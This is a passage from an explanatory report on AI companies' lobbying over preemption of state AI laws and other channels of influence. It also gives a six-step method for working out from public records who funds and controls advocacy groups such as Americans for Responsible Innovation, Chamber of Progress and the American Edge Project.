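Supporters of preemption did better where they needed fewer people to agree. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules were considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. This gave the companies much of what they had wanted from Congress, though the order can't by itself cancel a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws.

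How much of this the companies' lobbying achieved is hard to tell. Trump strongly supported preemption, so under the subsidy theory the lobbying would have helped an ally rather than persuaded an opponent. The companies' influence in Colorado is similarly unclear. The replacement law that the governor signed on 14 May relies mostly on notices to the public, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have frightened legislators into the change, but the legislature had its own reasons to reconsider a law that businesses disliked.

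The companies succeeded most clearly in setting the agenda. Congress has had to consider preemption repeatedly since 2025, despite having rejected it. The White House plan of March 2026 asked Congress to act by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the plan would also have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits and that the technology industry praised it.

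By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI rules, and its main proposal had shifted in the states' favor. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

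On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House in the midterms, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. If Congress adopts that version, the companies that wanted a single national rulebook will have lost on the main issue, despite their money and the president's support. But Congress would still have to specify who decides whether a state law is stricter, which could give the companies another chance to prevail.

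### Influence that lobbying registers leave out

Some of the help that organisations give officials is never reported as lobbying. Federal law exempts testimony at public hearings and formal comments on proposed rules, as Leech and colleagues note, although the government publishes most of both. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for comment that touched on AI. They removed short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files, then used an AI model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

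Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited significantly less research and law than those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. But the comparison excluded attached reports, where a company might put its data, and companies can also give officials information in private.

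An agency can cite a comment without changing the rule because of it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Research funding is harder to trace, because a grant may come years before anyone uses the results in a policy debate. Companies pay for doctoral programmes, joint grants and academics who hold a second post in industry, according to the studies that Birhane and colleagues review. Technology companies have also been major sponsors of the conference where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper. Philanthropies fund research too. The lab that produced the paper lists the MacArthur Foundation and two bodies linked to Pierre Omidyar among its supporters, and Omidyar's philanthropies have also funded Encode. The Future of Life Institute makes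 large grants to other charities. The source of funding doesn't show whether a particular piece of research is sound.

Lobbying reports have no line for fellows whom outside funders pay to work in government. In 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Later that year Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In both cases an intermediary chose the fellows, which limits the funders' control, but the fellows advised officials on a subject in which their funders had a strong interest.

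Advisory seats work in a similar way. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet to a board on AI safety and security, along with Maya Wiley, who runs the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The department announced the members' names, but it was much harder to find out what each member asked for in private.

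## How to classify an organisation from public records

Lobbying totals measure influence poorly, but public records are better at showing what kind of organisation is behind a campaign, who funds it and who runs it. Checking the main records takes six steps and about an hour, and the databases are free.

| Step | Where to look | What a match shows | What a blank result doesn't show | Usual error |
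|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the legal entity and tax category | IRS Tax Exempt Organization Search; ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer | Which rules on lobbying, elections and donors apply | That the group is a company or doesn't exist; it may be new, tiny or part of another body | Confusing two groups with similar names |
| 2. Search federal lobbying filings for it as registrant and as client | LDA.gov | That it lobbied or paid for lobbying, through whom and on what | That it leaves policy alone; advertisements don't require registration | Adding outside firms' fees to its own total |
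| 3. Read its latest Form 990 | Nonprofit Explorer, or a copy from the group | Income, board, lobbying fees, grants, some links to other bodies | That no donor dominates, or that it has no sister organisation | Treating a two-year-old return as current |
| 4. Search from the funder's side | Foundations' returns; companies' political spending pages | A payment or a working relationship | That no company pays; direct gifts may leave no public trace | Treating any payment as control |
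| 5. Check election and state filings | FEC.gov; state lobbying and campaign finance sites | Donors to its political committees; campaigns outside Washington | That it ran no political advertisements | Searching for the group but not its leaders |
| 6. Compare its positions with its funders' interests | Its letters and testimony; legislatures' bill analyses | Independence, if it opposed a funder on something costly | That the funder directs it; the two may simply agree | Counting a disagreement that costs the funder nothing |

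Three groups show how the steps work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a social welfare organisation that lobbies for AI rules. Chamber of Progress is a technology trade association that names its corporate partners. The American Edge Project, like ARI, is a social welfare organisation, but it campaigns against tighter regulation of technology companies, and Facebook (now Meta) reportedly funded it.

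### Step 1: the legal entity

A campaign's everyday name may differ from the one on its tax return. The American Edge Project files as American Edge, and ARI as Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd. The employer identification number on each return is a safer search term. ARI's is 93-3248564 and American Edge's is 84-3837074.

Searching by name can easily lead to the wrong group. ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* covers a charity that took in $2.49 million in 2024 and is a different organisation from ARI. The Center for Responsible Innovation, however, is ARI's sister charity.

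Chamber of Progress is on the IRS's list of tax-exempt organisations but not on its list of bodies that can receive deductible gifts, according to Impala's *Chamber of Progress*, an automated profile on a nonprofit data site. Its absence from the second list is normal for a trade association and usual for a social welfare organisation, so it doesn't show which of the two the group is.

ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer has gaps too. According to the notes on its entry for another group, *American Independent Media*, the database covers organisations that have filed a full return, the shorter Form 990-EZ or a foundation return, so a group that started this spring won't be there.

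### Step 2: federal lobbying filings

Americans for Responsible Innovation filed as a registrant and reported $230,000 in expenses for the third quarter of 2024, using Method A. It listed two staff lobbyists and no affiliated organisations, though it could still have large donors.

ARI is also a client of several firms. When Neil Hill Global Strategies registered to lobby for ARI, it entered the client as "Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)", while ARI's own reports leave out the abbreviation. The register lists the two names as separate clients, so a reader who opens only one entry will miss part of the lobbying.

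Legis1 puts ARI's lobbying at $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026, and lists $980,000 in fees to three outside firms. The total may count those fees twice, in which case the correct figure is about $1.83 million. Seven quarters at $230,000 would come to $1.61 million, which is closer to the lower figure, though ARI may well have spent more as it grew. Adding up only ARI's own quarterly reports would settle the question.

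Readers should search for Chamber of Progress under its own name, as they would for any trade association. An empty result for American Edge would mean very little, because its best-documented work is advertising.

### Step 3: the tax return

ARI's revenue rose from about $502,000 in 2023 to $5.24 million in 2024, according to Siviq's copy of its return. More than half of its 2024 spending went to advocacy and lobbying, including $467,500 to two outside lobbying firms.

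One of those firms, Navigators Global, received $240,000 from ARI that year, but Legis1 lists only $140,000 for the firm since April 2024. ARI may have paid some of the money earlier in 2024, or counted work as lobbying that the firm did not. Legis1 could also be wrong. The firm's quarterly reports would show which explanation is right.

The return's list of large donors has both the names and the amounts blanked out, so it doesn't show directly whether one donor dominates. The balance sheet shows that at the end of 2024, donors still owed ARI $3.1 million in pledges, equal to 59 percent of the year's revenue. ARI had only about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for about five weeks of spending at the 2024 rate. It therefore depended heavily on the donors who made those pledges, but the balance sheet doesn't show how many there were.

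ARI's board had three voting members, two of them independent. On Form 990, "independent" mostly means that a director isn't on the payroll and has no business dealings with the organisation, so even the biggest donor can qualify.

Like the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, ARI answered "no" to the question about related organisations, but ARI owed $110,283 to the Center for Responsible Innovation. Holdings, a site that lists nonprofits, gives that charity's revenue as $4.6 million. Anyone who relied only on the "no" would have missed a sister organisation almost as large as ARI.

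American Edge's first tax return shows a single donation of $4 million between December 2019 and October 2020, according to *Working the Refs*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that is very critical of Facebook. Facebook told the Washington Post in May 2020 that it was contributing to American Edge, so the donation almost certainly came from Facebook.

The watchdog concludes that Facebook was the group's only funder, which is reasonable for that period but unproven for later years. ITPro's *Facebook reportedly spearheading political-advocacy group* said in 2020 that Facebook was leading the effort to start the coalition but that, according to sources, other companies were involved.

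The later figures are much larger. According to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, American Edge received $38 million from Meta in its first two fiscal years and then $47.5 million from an unknown source in the third. Intellispect, another data site, puts American Edge's revenue for the year to October 2023 at $31.9 million. The total is about $117 million, of which public reporting ties about a third to Meta. The rest may also have come from Meta, but nobody has shown that it did.

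Form 990 also lists the grants a group makes. American Edge gave eight of its coalition's members between $7,500 and $25,000 each in 2020, and the Tech Transparency Project counted at least 12 of the 24 members as receiving money from American Edge or Facebook. This is good evidence that the coalition was less broad than its member list suggested, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's views. One recipient, the conservative think tank Lexington Institute, said on the last page of its paper that American Edge had paid for it. American Edge made 14 grants totalling $160,000 in 2025, according to the grant database Grantable.

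Chamber of Progress had revenue of $9.7 million in 2024, according to Impala, which also lists $1.6 million from the Advanced Technology Alliance. A reader would then have to look up the Alliance in the same way.

### Step 4: the funder's side

Impala's profile of ARI names the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as its main funder, with $16.8 million. That can't all be income from 2023 and 2024, when ARI took in only $5.75 million. The figure may include later grants or be a mistake, so it needs checking. The fund's own tax return should list its grants by recipient, and ARI's identification number would confirm a match.

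The name suggests a link to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic. If so, ARI's money comes partly from someone with a stake in an AI company that wants more regulation. That would be relevant to commercial gain, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic had any say in ARI's work.

Companies' own disclosures vary a lot in detail. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* is unusually good. It shows that the consulting company paid the Business Roundtable $350,000 in dues, of which 24 percent, or $84,000, went to lobbying. Meta publishes a much longer list of the organisations it worked with in 2025 but gives no amounts.

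Meta lists the American Edge Project under "third-party groups", along with the digital rights group Access Now, the Brookings Institution and the Federalist Society. The entry shows that Meta and American Edge still had a relationship in 2025, but not whether Meta was still funding the group.

Meta's list omits Chamber of Progress and the Digital Childhood Alliance. Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the Alliance, a child safety coalition. Meta calls the list "representative", so a missing name isn't evidence that Meta gave nothing.

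A funder can also disappear from one record because it starts giving through another body. From 2015 to 2019, Facebook listed the National Black Chamber of Commerce among the organisations it paid. The chamber dropped off the list in 2020, the year it received $10,000 from American Edge. Someone who checked only Facebook's disclosures could think the relationship had ended.

### Step 5: election and state filings

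ARI has a small political committee, ARI PAC, which appears to have started 2026 with less than $20,000. A search for ARI in the FEC's records would find the committee but miss a more important connection. Brad Carson, ARI's unpaid president in 2024, later founded Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic. Having had the same leader doesn't mean that the two organisations share money, but it is a good reason to search for directors' names as well as the organisation's.

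Washington State lists Chamber of Progress as an employer of lobbyists (Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Chamber of Progress*). Employers there must file an annual report for any year they have a registered lobbyist, even if the lobbyist did nothing, so the listing alone doesn't show how active the group was.

American Edge's advertising is easier to find in social media companies' ad archives than in government records. From February to June 2024, it spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on Facebook ads that warned against AI regulation, according to Transformer, which used Meta's Ad Library. Many of the ads urged people to write to their representatives but didn't identify the bills they opposed.

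Names can also mislead. Meta says it supports state candidates through four political organisations, including the American Technology Excellence Project. A reader could easily confuse it with the American Edge Project, a separate organisation, and attribute one's money to the other.

### Step 6: positions and interests

At its launch, Chamber of Progress (2021) called itself a centre-left industry coalition, and its first act was to urge Congress to pass voting rights legislation. It also planned to work on income inequality and the social safety net, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Technology companies give up little by supporting these positions, so they are weak evidence of independence.

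Chamber of Progress's record in 2022 is a better test, because the bills involved would have cost companies money. It opposed a Seattle bill on pay for gig drivers and a California bill on algorithms, and told the Justice Department that it had "substantial concerns" about technology competition bills. In all three cases it sided with the industry, even though one concerned the pay of low-income workers.

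In November 2026 the group called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Several AI companies also want federal standards, partly to replace differing state laws, so the call would count as opposition to the group's partners only if the group backed a specific rule they were fighting.

In 2021 Facebook and American Edge ran ads that appeared to conflict but were about different laws. Facebook's ads welcomed new internet regulation but left out antitrust reform, the main threat to its business at the time. American Edge campaigned against antitrust reform, with ads warning that regulation would help China. Its ads on AI also fit the views of Meta, which has opposed many attempts to regulate AI models.

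This step doesn't work for ARI because its funders aren't known. ARI opposed federal preemption, but so did Anthropic, so that position doesn't show whether ARI would oppose Anthropic.

### Findings for the three groups

| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Chamber of Progress | American Edge Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cannot be determined. Two of three directors were independent in 2024, but the main donors are unnamed | Depends on companies for money. By its own account they have no vote or board seats | Facebook led its creation and almost certainly supplied its first $4 million. Who has paid since 2021 is unknown |
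| Commercial gain | Cannot be determined without the donors. One unconfirmed lead points to an Anthropic investor | Clear for the technology industry | Clear for Meta |
| Disclosure | Files lobbying reports; withholds donors, as the law allows | Names its partners; how much each one pays isn't public | Withholds donors, as the law allows; Facebook confirmed its support in 2020 |
| Best description | Advocacy nonprofit with unknown main funders | Industry trade association | Advocacy nonprofit that Facebook helped to create and fund |

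Control of Chamber of Progress is the hardest of these to judge. The group states that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". This differs from a trade association whose members fill its board, and it makes it unlikely that any single company dictates what the group does. But partners can leave and withdraw their funding, and the group can anticipate what would make them do so.

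Whether American Edge was a front group is also arguable. Facebook's funding of its early years is well documented, and the company's role in starting it suggests a good deal of influence. But nobody has published evidence that Facebook approved its ads or chose its directors, and Facebook admitted its involvement within months. It is accurate to call American Edge a company-backed group, but the term "front group" requires evidence of direction that isn't public. The case for using that term is still stronger than it is for most groups described that way.

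### Two false inferences

**Agreeing with a company doesn't make a group its front.** The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and Carnegie Mellon University, which has its own reasons to care about AI policy. Ten of the 24 supporters other than Meta are also on Meta's list of groups it worked with in 2025. Meta's money may have influenced those ten, but they include the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, which have many other members. A shared position and a payment don't show that Meta directed a group's actions.

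A group that wants more regulation can also agree with an AI company without being its front. ARI and Anthropic both opposed preemption, but so did many state legislators of both parties.

**Being a nonprofit doesn't make a group independent.** All three groups in the table are nonprofits. Chamber of Progress is open about representing an industry. ARI and American Edge have the same tax category and the same right to keep their donors private, yet one of them got its start from a company with a lot to lose from regulation. Tax status determines which rules a group must follow, but it doesn't show who influences the group. Even a charity can depend almost entirely on one source of funding, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025.

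### When the answer is "cannot be determined"

Sometimes the evidence still fits more than one explanation after all six steps, and no public record is required to include the missing information. The correct answer is then "cannot be determined", not a guess based on the group's politics. Each question should be judged separately. For example, Meta's commercial interest in American Edge's campaigns is clear, but the source of the group's $47.5 million is not.

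Funding should be called unknowable only after the relevant records have been checked. For ARI, that includes the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's return, which may list a grant to ARI. ARI's own return for 2025, due by mid-November 2026 if ARI uses the calendar year, may also help. A useful classification therefore includes the date of the search and names the document that could change the verdict.

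ARI's blank donor list is no more evidence of hidden industry money than any other social welfare organisation's. The finding about American Edge is stronger because it draws on a single donation in its tax return, Facebook's statements and press reporting. Without those, its funders would be as hard to identify as ARI's.
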